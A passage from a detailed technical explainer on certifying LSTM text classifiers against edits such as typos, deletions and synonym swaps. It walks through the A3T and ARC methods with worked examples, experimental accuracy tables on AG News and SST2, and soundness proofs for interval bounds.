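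The hull also contains strings that the specification forbids. "bb", at (2, 2), lies on its edge but would take two uses of the predecessor rule, and the corner (1, 3) is "ac", which neither rule can produce from "cc". Pooling the budgets discards the information about which rule each unit belongs to. This matters most when the rules have effects of different sizes. Suppose one rule raises a score by up to 5 and may apply once, and another raises it by up to 1 and may apply three times. The true maximum gain is 5 + 3 = 8, but the hull stretches every displacement by the pooled budget of 4, so its bound is 4 × 5 = 20.

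### Why the hull contains every allowed sentence

Take any sentence y in S(x). It comes from q edits, where q is at most Δ. Each edit, made alone, gives one of the points xᵢ. Since the edits share no words and none changes the length, each alters its own coordinates and leaves all the others where they were. The displacement of y is therefore the sum of the q separate displacements:

y = x + Σ (xᵢ − x), summed over the q edits.

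Since vᵢ − x = Δ(xᵢ − x), each separate displacement is (vᵢ − x)/Δ. Substituting this gives

y = (1 − q/Δ) x + Σ (1/Δ) vᵢ.

The weights are all at least 0 and add up to 1 − q/Δ + q/Δ = 1. So y is a weighted average of x and the stretched points, and therefore lies in the hull.

The second step of this argument fails for deletion, even if the network pads every sentence with blanks to a fixed length. Each deletion shifts the words after it, so adding the displacements from two single deletions doesn't give the displacement from making both. If both deleted words come before position 10, each deletion alone replaces the tenth word with the eleventh, and the sum is twice the difference between those two vectors. The correct displacement is the difference between the twelfth and the tenth. The argument also assumes that a word's vector doesn't depend on its neighbours, and Huang and colleagues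 explicitly exclude vectors that do.

### How tight the region is

Suppose ten positions all have the value 0, one edit raises one position by 1, and the budget is two edits. The allowed set has 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 members. The hull has eleven corners: the origin and the ten points with 2 in one position and 0 in the rest. Independent intervals would ignore the budget and give each position the range [0, 1].

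| Quantity | True maximum | Hull | Independent intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ten positions | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| First position alone | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The hull is exact for the sum because two edits at any positions add 2, and so does one edit stretched to double its effect. It is too large for the first position alone, where only one edit can apply but the hull includes twice that edit's real effect. The independent intervals give a tighter bound there.

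The same pattern holds for any weighted sum of the positions. Let gᵢ be the most that a single edit at position i can add, or 0 if every edit there lowers the sum. The true maximum increase is the sum of the δ largest gains. The hull gives δ times the largest gain, and independent intervals give the sum of all the gains. The hull bound is therefore close to the true maximum when many positions matter about equally and loose when one word dominates. I would expect one word to dominate often in film reviews, where "terrible" may count for far more than its neighbours, though nobody in this literature seems to have measured this.

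Intervals have to replace the hull at some point, but replacing it at the input would give each of the ten positions the range [0, 2] and bound their sum at 20, which is worse than ignoring the budget. Huang and colleagues instead run every corner through the first layer and take the smallest and largest output of each unit. If the layer is affine, these ranges are exact over the hull, because a weighted sum over a hull always reaches its extremes at corners. This is why A3T requires an affine first layer.

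After the first layer, interval arithmetic no longer enforces the edit budget. Suppose a convolutional layer adds up every three neighbouring positions, giving eight windows, and the next layer adds up the windows. Two edits near the middle each count in three windows, so the true maximum of the final sum is 6. The hull bounds each window by 2, and interval arithmetic then adds 8 × 2 = 16, as though both edits could fall in every window. Independent intervals give 8 × 3 = 24, so the hull still helps, but far less than it did for a single sum.

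*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) keeps the budget for longer. It bounds the output of the whole network by linear functions of the input, then computes the exact extreme of each linear function under at most δ synonym substitutions. A dynamic program goes through the sentence word by word and records the best value reachable with 0, 1, ..., δ substitutions. At each word, it either keeps the original or replaces it with the best synonym, which uses one substitution. In the example with ten positions, this gives the correct answer for both quantities, 2 and 1. The method also covers Transformers, but the dynamic program handles only substitutions.

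The hull also grows with the distance between the vectors of a word and its substitutes. Huang and colleagues tested this with counter-fitted word vectors, adjusted so that synonyms lie closer together and antonyms further apart. For an ordinarily trained network and one substitution, the share of sentences they could certify rose by up to 33.2 percentage points.

### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained a character-level network on AG News, and both a word-level and a character-level network on SST2. AG News contains news stories on four topics, with 30,000 training and 1,900 test examples per topic. SST2 is the version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with two labels, positive and negative, and has 67,349 training sentences. The SST2 networks had few layers and the same design as those of Huang and colleagues.

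After letter swaps and keyboard errors, one news story began "yk. compnay wins granf to st8dy peptides", and the ordinary network changed its label from science to world news. In an SST2 review, replacing "a dream cast" with "a dreaming casting" changed the label from positive to negative. This second example is weaker evidence because "dreaming" is hardly a synonym of "dream" there.

To keep enumeration feasible, Zhang and colleagues restricted the character-level edits. On AG News, they allowed edits only to the first 30 or 35 characters. On SST2, edits could apply anywhere in the sentence, but each rule could be used at most once.

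The table gives normal accuracy followed by exhaustive accuracy. Character substitutions replace a character with a keyboard neighbour, and word substitutions replace a word with a synonym. Word deletions remove only stop words. HotFlip augmentation trains on altered sentences that the attack finds, without using bounds.

| Edits | Ordinary training | HotFlip augmentation | A3T(HotFlip) | A3T(search) |
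|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AG News, characters (budgets of 2)** | | | | |
| Swap, substitution | 87.5 / 60.1 | 86.6 / 84.9 | 86.4 / 86.4 | 86.9 / 86.8 |
| Deletion, substitution | 87.5 / 62.5 | 85.8 / 82.7 | 87.2 / 85.7 | 87.6 / 86.2 |
| Insertion, substitution | 87.5 / 59.0 | 86.8 / 82.6 | 87.4 / 85.5 | 87.9 / 86.5 |
| **SST2, words (budgets of 2)** | | | | |
| Deletion, substitution | 82.4 / 64.4 | 80.8 / 68.3 | 80.2 / 70.2 | 79.9 / 71.2 |
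| Duplication, substitution | 82.4 / 47.9 | 80.8 / 56.0 | 79.9 / 57.7 | 79.0 / 62.7 |
| Deletion, duplication, substitution | 82.4 / 42.4 | 81.2 / 51.0 | 78.8 / 55.1 | 77.7 / 59.8 |
| **SST2, characters (budgets of 1)** | | | | |
| Swap, substitution | 77.0 / 23.0 | 71.4 / 34.8 | 73.6 / 35.2 | 70.2 / 38.7 |
| Deletion, substitution | 77.0 / 25.8 | 76.6 / 38.0 | 75.3 / 32.9 | 72.5 / 44.8 |
| Insertion, substitution | 77.0 / 24.4 | 76.1 / 33.4 | 72.4 / 44.7 | 71.6 / 55.2 |

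The paper prints A3T(search)'s exhaustive accuracy for swaps and substitutions on SST2 as 48.7 rather than 38.7, which is almost certainly a misprint. It lists the gain over ordinary training as 15.7 points, and ordinary training reaches 23.0, which gives 38.7. Zhang and colleagues also state average gains for A3T(search) of 20.3 points over ordinary training, 14.6 over training on randomly altered sentences and 6.7 over HotFlip augmentation. All three averages are correct only if the figure is 38.7.

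A3T(search) has the highest exhaustive accuracy in every row. On AG News it loses almost no normal accuracy, and nearly every story that the network labels correctly is still labeled correctly under all the permitted edits. However, the AG News result covers only the first few words of each story.

A3T raised the word-level network's exhaustive accuracy from 64.4% to 71.2% with deletions, from 47.9% to 62.7% with duplications, and from 42.4% to 59.8% with both. Normal accuracy fell by 2.5, 3.4 and 4.7 points respectively. With both kinds of edit, the share of correctly labelled sentences that some edit could cause the network to mislabel fell from 49% with ordinary training to 23% with A3T. Larger budgets at test time lowered the exhaustive accuracy of a word-level A3T network only slightly.

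As with the typos that Huang and colleagues tested, HotFlip accuracy would have been misleading. On character-level SST2 with insertions, the network trained by HotFlip augmentation classified 70.4% of test sentences correctly under the HotFlip attack, compared with 65.0% for A3T(search). Under enumeration, it classified only 33.4% correctly, compared with 55.2% for A3T(search).

### How much the bounds contribute

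The two versions of A3T differ only in how they search, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the search from that of the bounds. Averaged over the nine rows, A3T(HotFlip) beats HotFlip augmentation by about 2.4 points of exhaustive accuracy, and A3T(search) beats A3T(HotFlip) by a further 4.3. Most of the advantage over HotFlip augmentation therefore appears only when the search is exhaustive. With the weaker search, bounding the substitutions lowered accuracy on character-level SST2 with deletions, where A3T(HotFlip) reached 32.9 and HotFlip augmentation 38.0. Zhang and colleagues say that both versions outperform HotFlip augmentation, which is true on average but not in that row.

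The experiments don't include a training method that searches all of S(x) and uses no bounds, so they don't show how much of A3T(search)'s lead such a method would match. Exhaustive search would be very slow for most of these specifications, which is a reason to use bounds, but it might have been feasible for character-level SST2, with budgets of 1.

### Training on bounds alone

Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite extreme, putting every edit in Sabs and searching none. This is possible only for swaps combined with substitutions, because the other specifications include edits that change the length of the text.

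| Swap and substitution | Normal | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, bounds alone | not given | 86.9 |
| AG News, A3T(search) | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| SST2 characters, bounds alone | 58.8 | 47.0 |
| SST2 characters, A3T(search) | 70.2 | 38.7 |

On AG News, bounding every edit worked as well as A3T. On SST2, it lowered normal accuracy by 18.2 points compared with ordinary training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to over-approximating the perturbation space. They also describe its exhaustive accuracy of 47.0 as much lower than that of both versions of A3T, but in their own results it is well above the 35.2 of A3T(HotFlip) and the corrected 38.7 of A3T(search). Even the misprinted 48.7 for A3T(search) would be only slightly higher.

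On this specification, training on bounds alone produced a more robust network than A3T by exhaustive accuracy, the measure the paper treats as decisive, but not necessarily a better one. The two labels in SST2 are about equally common, so a classifier that always answers "positive" would have a normal accuracy of about 50. Its exhaustive accuracy would also be about 50, since no edit could change its answer, and that is higher than eight of the nine SST2 character-level figures for networks trained with HotFlip augmentation or A3T. The network trained on bounds alone has a normal accuracy of 58.8, only about 9 points above this classifier. A3T's advantage here is that it keeps normal accuracy above 70 while improving on the exhaustive accuracy of ordinary training.

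The two datasets likely behave so differently because of where the edits could fall. The AG News edits could reach only the first 35 characters, so the network could rely on the rest of the story, which was fixed, while the SST2 edits could fall anywhere in a short sentence. The size of the hull doesn't explain the difference, since the AG News hull, with budgets of 2 and 2, stretches each displacement by a factor of 4, and the SST2 hull, with budgets of 1 and 1, stretches it by a factor of only 2.

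Swaps also seem to be harder to bound than substitutions. The character-level network that Huang and colleagues trained on bounds for three keyboard errors had an exhaustive accuracy of 73.1, against 47.0 here for one swap and one keyboard error. The comparison is rough, since the two groups trained separately. But a network can learn to treat a letter and its keyboard neighbour alike with little loss of accuracy, whereas a swap can exchange any two adjacent letters, and a network that treated all letters alike could not recognise words.

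## ARC, part one: sharing the work between sentences with the same beginning

A3T can bound only edits that preserve the length of a sentence. But an LSTM's state has the same number of entries no matter how many words it has read (200 in the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained), so the states reached by a shortened sentence and a lengthened one can be compared directly. ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification) works with these states.

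The label depends only on the last state. To certify a sentence x, it is therefore enough to know the set of final states

F = {LSTM(z, h₀) : z in S(x)}

where LSTM(z, h) is the state that the network reaches by reading the words of z in order, starting from the state h. The classifier is robust on x exactly when every state in F gives a negative loss.

Zhang and colleagues first derive equations that give F exactly, without running the network separately on each sentence. They then solve these equations approximately, using intervals in place of sets of states.

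### Reading a shared beginning once

In the earlier example, "to the movie" can have at most one deletion ("to" or "the") and at most one substitution ("film" or "movies" for "movie"). Three of the nine variants have three words and six have two, so running the LSTM on each one separately takes 3 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 21 steps.

Many of these steps are repeats. "To the movie", "to the film" and "to the movies" all begin with "to the", so the network's state after those two words is the same in all three. Computing the state only once for each distinct beginning, or prefix, takes far fewer steps.

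| Length of prefix | Distinct prefixes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | to; the | 2 |
| 2 | to the; the movie; the film; the movies; to movie; to film; to movies | 7 |
| 3 | to the movie; to the film; to the movies | 3 |

That makes 12 steps, or 43% fewer.

Sharing saves more steps when the edits come late in the sentence. If ten words that no rule can change come before "to the movie", enumeration takes 21 + 9 × 10 = 111 steps, but sharing takes only 12 + 10 = 22, because all nine variants begin with the same ten words. If the ten words come afterwards, sharing takes 12 + 9 × 10 = 102 steps, because the variants already differ and the network has to process the ten words once from each of nine states.

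### What to record about each state

To share prefixes without listing the sentences, ARC needs information about how each state can continue, which the state itself doesn't contain. In the example, the network is in the same state after reading "to" whether or not "the" has just been deleted. If nothing has changed, the next input word is "the" and one deletion is still available. If "the" has been deleted, the next input word is "movie" and no deletion is left.

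Zhang and colleagues therefore group the states into sets H(S, i, j) with three indices:

- j is the number of words of the original sentence that the edits have consumed, including words that were left alone or deleted.
- i is the number of words in the altered prefix, which is also the number of words the LSTM has read.
- S is a specification whose budgets state exactly how often each rule has been used so far.

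Formally, H(S, i, j) contains LSTM(z, h₀) for every string z of i words that the rules in S can make from the first j words of x, using each rule's full budget. So the state after "to" belongs to both H(∅, 1, 1) and H({(Tdel, 1)}, 1, 2), where ∅ means no rule has been used.

Strictly speaking, i is redundant. Since each rule replaces s words with t words, the length of the altered prefix follows from the other two indices:

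i = j + the sum of (tₖ − sₖ)δₖ over the rules Tₖ in S.

For example, with one deletion and three words consumed, i can only be 3 − 1 = 2, so H({(Tdel, 1)}, i, 3) is empty for every other i. Zhang and colleagues use this fact when they count ARC's steps. The index i would matter if a single rule could return strings of different lengths, but their language does not allow such rules.

### Splitting "at most" into "exactly"

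A specification sets upper limits on the number of edits, whereas H is defined for exact numbers of edits. H can still be used for a specification because the perturbation space is the union of its (δ1 + 1) × ... × (δn + 1) tight perturbation spaces. The example has 2 × 2 = 4 of these, and the film-review specification Sreview, with four budgets of 1 and one of 2, has 2⁴ × 3 = 48.

The set F is the union of H(S′, i, N) over all these tight spaces S′, where N is the length of the original sentence and i has only one possible value for each S′. Every list of edits that the specification permits uses each rule a definite number of times, so it falls into exactly one tight space, and the union covers every sentence these edits can produce.

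A recurrence could also use "at most" in place of "exactly", but the same state would then appear in many sets. For example, "to the movie" uses no edits, so its final state would appear in all four sets, which allow no edits, one deletion, one substitution, and one of each.

### The recurrence

Consider how a prefix in H(S, i, j) can end. There are two possibilities.

**No edit touches input word j.** The altered prefix then ends with xⱼ, and the i − 1 words before it come from applying all the edits in S to the first j − 1 input words. The network therefore reads xⱼ starting from each state in H(S, i − 1, j − 1).

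**If a rule Tₖ made the ending**, it replaced the last sₖ of the j input words with tₖ words and used one unit of its budget. The text before the ending has i − tₖ words and comes from the first j − sₖ input words. Its states are in H(S − Tₖ, i − tₖ, j − sₖ), where S − Tₖ is S with the budget of Tₖ reduced by 1. The network reads each possible replacement starting from each of these states.

Write w for the sₖ input words that end at position j. Then

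H(S, i, j) = {LSTM(xⱼ, h) : h in H(S, i − 1, j − 1)}

together with, for each rule Tₖ in S such that φₖ(w) = 1,

{LSTM(r, h) : r in fₖ(w), h in H(S − Tₖ, i − tₖ, j − sₖ)}.

The computation starts from H(∅, 0, 0) = {h₀}, where h₀ is the state before the network reads anything. For a deletion, r is the empty string, so LSTM(r, h) = h and the state is copied into another set. For a substitution, sₖ = tₖ = 1 and the network reads one synonym at a time. For swapping two neighbouring words, sₖ = tₖ = 2.

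Each rule consumes at least one input word, so every set on the right-hand side has a smaller j. ARC can therefore fill in all the sets for j = 1, then those for j = 2, and so on to the end of the sentence.

### Why the recurrence is exact

The proof in the ARC paper is by induction on i, j and S, though induction on j alone is enough when every rule consumes at least one word. For j = 0, the only string is the empty one and the only state is h₀. Suppose all sets with fewer than j consumed words are correct. Two things remain to be proved about H(S, i, j).

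First, the recurrence includes every string that belongs in the set. Any such string z is produced by a list of matches. If no match includes word j, removing the last word of z leaves a string that the induction assumption covers. Otherwise, exactly one match ends at word j. Because matches can't overlap, all the others lie within the first j − sₖ words, so removing this match and the words it produced leaves a string in H(S − Tₖ, i − tₖ, j − sₖ), which the induction assumption also covers.

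The second is that the recurrence adds only states that belong in the set. Adding the new match to any valid list of matches for the shorter prefix gives another valid list, because the new match starts after all the others have ended and every match function is applied to the original sentence. In both directions, the states agree because an LSTM processes its input in order, so reading z′ and then r gives the same state as reading the combined string.

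The proof would fail if rules could rewrite each other's output. An ending might then be the result of several successive edits, and removing the last edit would not lead back to a prefix of the original sentence. The proof therefore depends on the semantics that Zhang and colleagues had defined for A3T, in which matches don't overlap and replacements are made in parallel.

The language also restricts a match function to checking the words it matches. This restriction appears unnecessary here, because the argument needs only a fixed list of valid matches in the original sentence. A match function that checked the whole original sentence would also give a fixed list, and the recurrence would work unchanged. The film-review rule that deletes "one of" before a superlative could then match just those two words, so a synonym could replace the superlative in the same variant.

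### The full table for "to the movie"

Each set contains states, and the table lists the prefixes that produce them, with i in brackets. A dash marks an empty set.

| Edits used so far | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | LSTM steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing read (0) | to (1) | to the (2) | to the movie (3) | 3 |
| One deletion | – | nothing read (0) | the; to (1) | the movie; to movie (2) | 3 |
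| One substitution | – | – | – | to the film; to the movies (3) | 2 |
| One of each | – | – | – | the film; the movies; to film; to movies (2) | 4 |

The top row is an ordinary run of the network on the original sentence. The other rows follow from it.

1. H({(Tdel, 1)}, 0, 1) comes from deleting "to". The network has read nothing, so the set contains h₀ and costs no steps.
2. H({(Tdel, 1)}, 1, 2) has two states. Leaving "the" alone after deleting "to" means reading "the" from h₀, which takes one step. Deleting "the" means copying the state after "to" from the top row.
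3. H({(Tdel, 1)}, 2, 3) comes from reading "movie" from each of these two states, because the deletion rule doesn't match "movie". This takes two steps.
4. H({(Tsub, 1)}, 3, 3) comes from reading "film" and "movies" from the state after "to the", which takes two steps.
5. H({(Tdel, 1), (Tsub, 1)}, 2, 3) comes from reading "film" and "movies" from the two states in item 2, which takes four steps.

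The total is 3 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 12, the number of distinct prefixes. The column for j = 3 contains 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 states, one for each sentence in S(x). The classifier is robust on this sentence if all nine give a negative loss, and it is not robust if any gives a positive loss. At this stage, the method therefore measures exhaustive accuracy exactly.

The recurrence can take more steps than there are distinct prefixes. For example, allowing at most one duplication in "very good" gives "very good", "very very good" and "very good good". These have five distinct prefixes, and enumeration takes 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 steps. The recurrence takes seven, because it treats each duplication as a single move that starts before the duplicated word. It reads "very" once for the original sentence and again as the first half of "very very". An implementation could avoid the repeated step by saving the state,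 but the equations as written include it.

### The case with substitutions only

If a specification allows only substitutions, every rule consumes one word and writes one word, so i always equals j. Only the position and the number of substitutions remain as indices.

The dynamic program of Xu and colleagues already worked this way. Let g(i, e) be the lowest total that the first i words can contribute to the linear bound when exactly e of them have been replaced. Then g(i, e) is the smaller of g(i − 1, e) plus the contribution of the original ith word, and g(i − 1, e − 1) plus the lowest contribution of any of that word's synonyms.

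For a sentence of length n, the minimum under a budget of δ is the lowest value of g(n, e) for e from 0 to δ. This final step uses the decomposition into δ + 1 tight spaces, one for each value of e.

Suppose three words contribute 2, 1 and 3, and their lowest-scoring synonyms contribute 0, 0 and 2. After two words with one substitution, the total is 0 + 1 = 1 if the first word was replaced and 2 + 0 = 2 if the second was. The method keeps only the 1. After the third word, g(3, 1) is the smaller of 1 + 3 = 4 and 3 + 2 = 5, so the minimum with at most one substitution is 4. Discarding the 2 is safe because the third word would add the same amount to either total.

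The same shortcut doesn't work for LSTM states. Suppose the state is one number, a lower final number is more dangerous, and the two possible states are 1 and 2. If the next word is "not" and the network reverses the sign, the states become −1 and −2, and the state that looked safer is now the more dangerous one. ARC therefore has to keep both states.

Zhang and colleagues call the method of Xu and colleagues a special case of ARC and treat g(i, e) as equivalent to H, ARC's set for i words and e substitutions. The indices and the two cases match, but g is a single number that bounds a linear function, while H is a set of network states.

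ARC covers many more kinds of edit than the earlier method. Unlike that method, it doesn't apply to Transformers, because they process all the words together and have no state that summarises a prefix.

The two methods also treat LSTMs differently. When Xu and colleagues used interval bounds alone, the bounds ignored the substitution budget, so an LSTM they trained this way on SST2 had the same certified accuracy, 78.2%, for every budget from one to six. ARC's index S records the number of edits as the network reads the sentence, so the bounds at each step can depend on that number.

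### Networks that read in other ways

A bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence once from each end and uses both final states. For the backward pass, Zhang and colleagues reverse the sentence and the rules, so a rule that turns "one of the funniest" into "the funniest" becomes one that turns "funniest the of one" into "funniest the". The backward pass can then share computation between sentences with the same ending.

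Each pass is exact on its own, but the two sets of states don't record which forward and backward states come from the same sentence. In the running example, nine forward and nine backward states give 81 pairs, but only nine of these pairs come from the same sentence. Pairing only states from the same tight space would leave 1 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 25 pairs.

This problem doesn't arise for the tree-LSTM, which reads a parse tree from the leaves upwards and combines the states of two branches at each node. Edits in one branch don't affect the other, so any two states can be combined as long as their edits add up to S. For exactly two deletions, a node combines left and right states with zero and two, one and one, and two and zero deletions. Deletion needs an extra case because it can remove a whole branch, such as "of the". If a branch contains only stop words, and no more than the budget allows,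 the other branch's states can replace the node's own.

Networks with attention need more states because they compute a weighted average of the states after every word, including the words in the middle of a replacement. If a rule exchanges "to" and "the", the network computes the state after "the" before it reads "to". No set H contains this state, because the exchange writes both words at once. Zhang and colleagues define a second family of sets that includes the states partway through a replacement.

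### Why sharing is not enough

Sharing prefixes removes repeated work, but the number of different states still grows. Take the 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word and at most two substitutions. It has 4,851 variants, so enumeration takes 4,851 × 20 = 97,020 steps. After j words there are 1 + 5j + 25 × C(j, 2) distinct prefixes, and adding these up for j from 1 to 20 gives

20 + 5 × 210 + 25 × 1,330 = 34,320 steps.

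Sharing therefore reduces the work by a factor of 2.8. For substitutions, this factor is close to δ + 1 and hardly changes with sentence length. A 40-word sentence has 19,701 variants, and sharing reduces the work from 788,040 steps to 270,640, a factor of 2.9. But doubling the length to 40 words multiplies the shared work by almost eight.

No exact method that runs the LSTM on every distinct prefix can do much better. Each altered sentence is itself a distinct prefix, so it needs at least one step. The 20-word sentence has up to 836,311 variants under two duplications and two substitutions, and each has its own final state. For the 300-character string with 20 billion variants, even one step per variant is too many.

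For two duplications and two substitutions, the recurrence has nine tight spaces and 21 values of j, from 0 to 20, so at most 9 × 21 = 189 sets can be non-empty. But the set for exactly two edits of each kind holds up to 726,750 states at the end of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the 189 sets but replace the states in each with a single interval for every entry of the state.

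## ARC, part two: replacing sets of states by intervals

The interval version of ARC stores two numbers for each entry of the state, a lower and an upper limit. For a network whose state has 200 entries, that is 400 numbers per set, whether the set holds one state or 726,750. Together the intervals describe a box that contains every state in the set, but also states that no altered sentence produces. ARC certifies a sentence only if the label is correct throughout the box, so these extra states can keep it from certifying some sentences but can't make a certificate wrong.

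### The recurrence on boxes

The box Ĥ(S, i, j) replaces H(S, i, j), the set of states after the edits in S have turned the first j input words into i words. Zhang and colleagues make three changes to the exact recurrence.

1. ARC encloses all the permitted replacements in one box instead of reading them one at a time. Write α(X) for the smallest box around a set X. If "movie" has the value 0.1 and "film" 0.15, α gives [0.1, 0.15]. A replacement of several words gets one box per position, so a rule that returns "quite good" or "very nice" also lets in "quite nice" and "very good".
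2. ARC computes the LSTM step on boxes. Write LSTM\*(E, B) for a box that contains LSTM(e, h) for every word vector e in the box E and every state h in the box B.
3. Where the exact recurrence collects states from several histories in one set, ARC joins their boxes, which means taking the smallest box around them. Joining [1, 2] and [10, 12] gives [1, 12], which contains 5 although neither interval does.

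With w again standing for the sₖ input words that end at position j, Ĥ(S, i, j) is the join of

LSTM\*(xⱼ, Ĥ(S, i − 1, j − 1))

and, for each rule Tₖ in S such that φₖ(w) = 1,

LSTM\*(α(fₖ(w)), Ĥ(S − Tₖ, i − tₖ, j − sₖ)).

The computation starts from a box whose limits are all 0. At the end of the sentence, ARC joins the final boxes of all the tight spaces into one box F̂, which replaces the set F of final states.

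Until that last join, ARC only joins histories that have used exactly the same edits, so the budget used is known for each box. The boxes' limits are exact when the state is just a running total, as in the dynamic program of Xu and colleagues, but usually not when it is an LSTM's state.

### "To the movie" with a one-number state

This example uses a toy cell whose state is one number, with h′ = 0.5h + e, where e is the value of the next word. The invented word values are 0.4 for "to", 0.8 for "the" and "movies", 1.0 for "movie", and 1.2 for "film". The specification is the same as before, with at most one deletion and one substitution.

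| Edits used so far | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | Interval steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| One deletion | 0 | [0.4, 0.8] | [1.2, 1.4] | 2 |
| One substitution | – | – | [1.3, 1.7] | 1 |
| One of each | – | – | [1.0, 1.6] | 1 |

The first join happens in the second row at j = 2. Deleting "to" and reading "the" from state 0 gives 0.8, while deleting "the" keeps the 0.4 that the network reached after "to". ARC joins these two states into the interval [0.4, 0.8], so it reads "movie" once instead of twice: 0.5 × [0.4, 0.8] + 1.0 = [1.2, 1.4].

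The last row saves the most steps. The words "film" and "movies" become the interval [0.8, 1.2], and a single step, 0.5 × [0.4, 0.8] + [0.8, 1.2] = [1.0, 1.6], covers four sentences. The total is 7 interval steps, compared with 12 ordinary steps for the exact recurrence.

Joining the last column gives F̂ = [1.0, 1.7]. If the classifier gives the correct label whenever the final number h exceeds 0.9, the loss is 0.9 − h. This is at most 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so ARC certifies the sentence. Both ends of F̂ come from real sentences ("to movies" gives 1.0 and "to the film" gives 1.7), so the bound is exact here.

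Intervals save no time for a sentence this short. An interval step takes about as long as two ordinary steps, so the seven steps here take about as long as 14 ordinary ones.

### Where the gates lose precision

The LSTM's 200 numbers are really two lists of 100, the hidden state and the cell state. For each word, the network computes three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and a candidate for the new content. It then updates both lists, entry by entry:

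new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × candidate

new hidden = output gate × tanh(new cell)

Each gate applies an increasing function to a weighted sum of the word vector and the old hidden state, so its interval follows from the ordinary rules. For products, ARC uses the four-corner rule of Jia and colleagues, which multiplies each limit of one interval by each limit of the other and keeps the smallest and largest results. For example, if a forget gate lies in [0.2, 0.8] and the old cell entry in [−2, 1], the four results are −0.4, 0.2, −1.6 and 0.8, so the product lies in [−1.6, 0.8].

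This rule is exact when the two factors vary independently, but in an LSTM they usually don't, because the same history produces both. Suppose one history leads to a cell entry of 1 and a forget gate of 0.9, and another to a cell entry of 3 and a gate of 0.3. Both products are 0.9. The interval calculation multiplies the smaller gate by the smaller entry and the larger gate by the larger entry, which gives [0.3, 2.7]. The next word's gates depend on this widened result, so the error also affects later products.

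Others have met the same difficulty with LSTMs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists the non-linear interaction of hidden states among the obstacles to certifying recurrent networks. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies networks that read text in images, reports that the certified share fell faster for its two LSTM-based models than for a Transformer as the permitted perturbation grew, and attributes this to the products inside the LSTM. The LSTM models' certified share also dropped markedly once the predicted text was longer than nine characters. The perturbations there are changes to an image, so the figures don't transfer to word edits, but an LSTM computes the same products in both settings.

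But the looseness depends heavily on the weights. Jia and colleagues built an artificial task in which the label says whether the first and last words of a sequence are equal, and allowed every word in between to change to any word in the vocabulary. An LSTM trained with interval bounds on sequences of three to ten words reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. To solve this task, the network has to retain information about the first word while processing the others. It plausibly learned to keep its forget gate near 1 and its input gate near 0 for the relevant cell entries, in which case their intervals would barely widen. Training got stuck unless the network had 300 hidden dimensions and first went through 50 epochs of ordinary training.

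There is also a theoretical reason not to blame intervals themselves. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves a theorem implying that interval arithmetic can in principle verify certain kinds of robustness to small numerical changes in the input. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but does not show that training will find it.

### A false alarm

In the toy example, suppose the state has two entries, a and b, that both follow the rule h′ = 0.5h + e, so they are equal after every sentence. Let the loss be a − b − 0.1. It equals −0.1 on all nine sentences, so the classifier is robust.

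ARC's final box gives [1.0, 1.7] for both a and b. The largest loss in this box is 1.7 − 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.6, so ARC doesn't certify the sentence. That loss occurs at a = 1.7 and b = 1.0, which would require a to come from "to the film" and b from "to movies". Treating the subtraction more carefully wouldn't help, because this point is already in the box. Albarghouthi, one of ARC's creators, calls intervals "non-relational" in his textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), since they record the range of each number but no relation between numbers. In 200 dimensions, the smallest box containing two states that differ in every entry has 2²⁰⁰ corners, only two of which are those states.

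Part of this loss of precision is avoidable. The published equations join the final boxes of all the tight spaces before computing the loss, but a user could compute the loss separately for each box and take the largest result. In the example, the widest of the four boxes is [1.0, 1.6], which gives a bound of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Certification still fails, but if the loss were a − b − 0.65, the joined box would give 0.05 and the separate boxes would give −0.05, which is a certificate. The separate calculation never gives a looser bound, and it requires one run of the final layer for each tight space.

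Zonotopes, another kind of region, can represent the relation itself. In a zonotope, each number is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. Here a = 1.35 + 0.35u and b = 1.35 + 0.35u with the same u between −1 and 1, so a − b is exactly 0. Zhang and colleagues mention that ARC could use zonotopes in place of intervals. However, ARC joins regions at nearly every word. Unlike boxes, two zonotopes generally have no smallest region of their kind that contains both, so each join would need its own approximation.

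### Why a bound below zero is a proof

A certificate requires F̂ to contain every state in F. The proof follows the order of the computation.

The starting box contains the starting state. Suppose every box for fewer than j consumed words contains its set of states, and let h be any state in H(S, i, j). By the exact recurrence, h arises in one of two ways.

- The network read xⱼ from some state h′ in H(S, i − 1, j − 1). By assumption h′ lies in the corresponding box, so applying LSTM\* to that box gives a box that contains h.
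- The network read a replacement r from some state h′ in H(S − Tₖ, i − tₖ, j − sₖ). The vectors of r lie in α(fₖ(w)), and h′ lies in its box by assumption. Applying LSTM\* once for each word of r therefore gives a box that contains h.

The join contains both boxes, so it contains h. This covers every j, and hence every final state.

The proof needs LSTM\* to enclose all true results. The four-corner rule ensures this because treating two linked factors as independent adds combinations and removes none. The same holds for the final layer and the loss. The upper limit U that ARC computes is therefore at least as large as the loss on any sentence in S(x), so if U is below 0, the classifier labels every sentence in S(x) correctly. U must be strictly below 0 because Zhang and colleagues count a tie, where the loss is exactly 0, as an error. The proof holds for any weights, so training affects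 only how often U falls below 0, and a certificate is equally valid for a network trained in the ordinary way.

If U is 0 or more, U alone does not show whether the classifier is right on every sentence in the set. Another network could have the same final box, [1.0, 1.7] for both entries, and actually reach a = 1.7 and b = 1.0 on one of the nine sentences. Its loss there would be 0.6, and ARC would report the same bound for both networks. To investigate further, a user can run HotFlip, which may find a counterexample, or the exact recurrence if the set is small enough. ARC proves an error only when the lower limit of the loss is also 0 or more, and then the classifier is wrong on every sentence in the set, including the original.

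### What it costs

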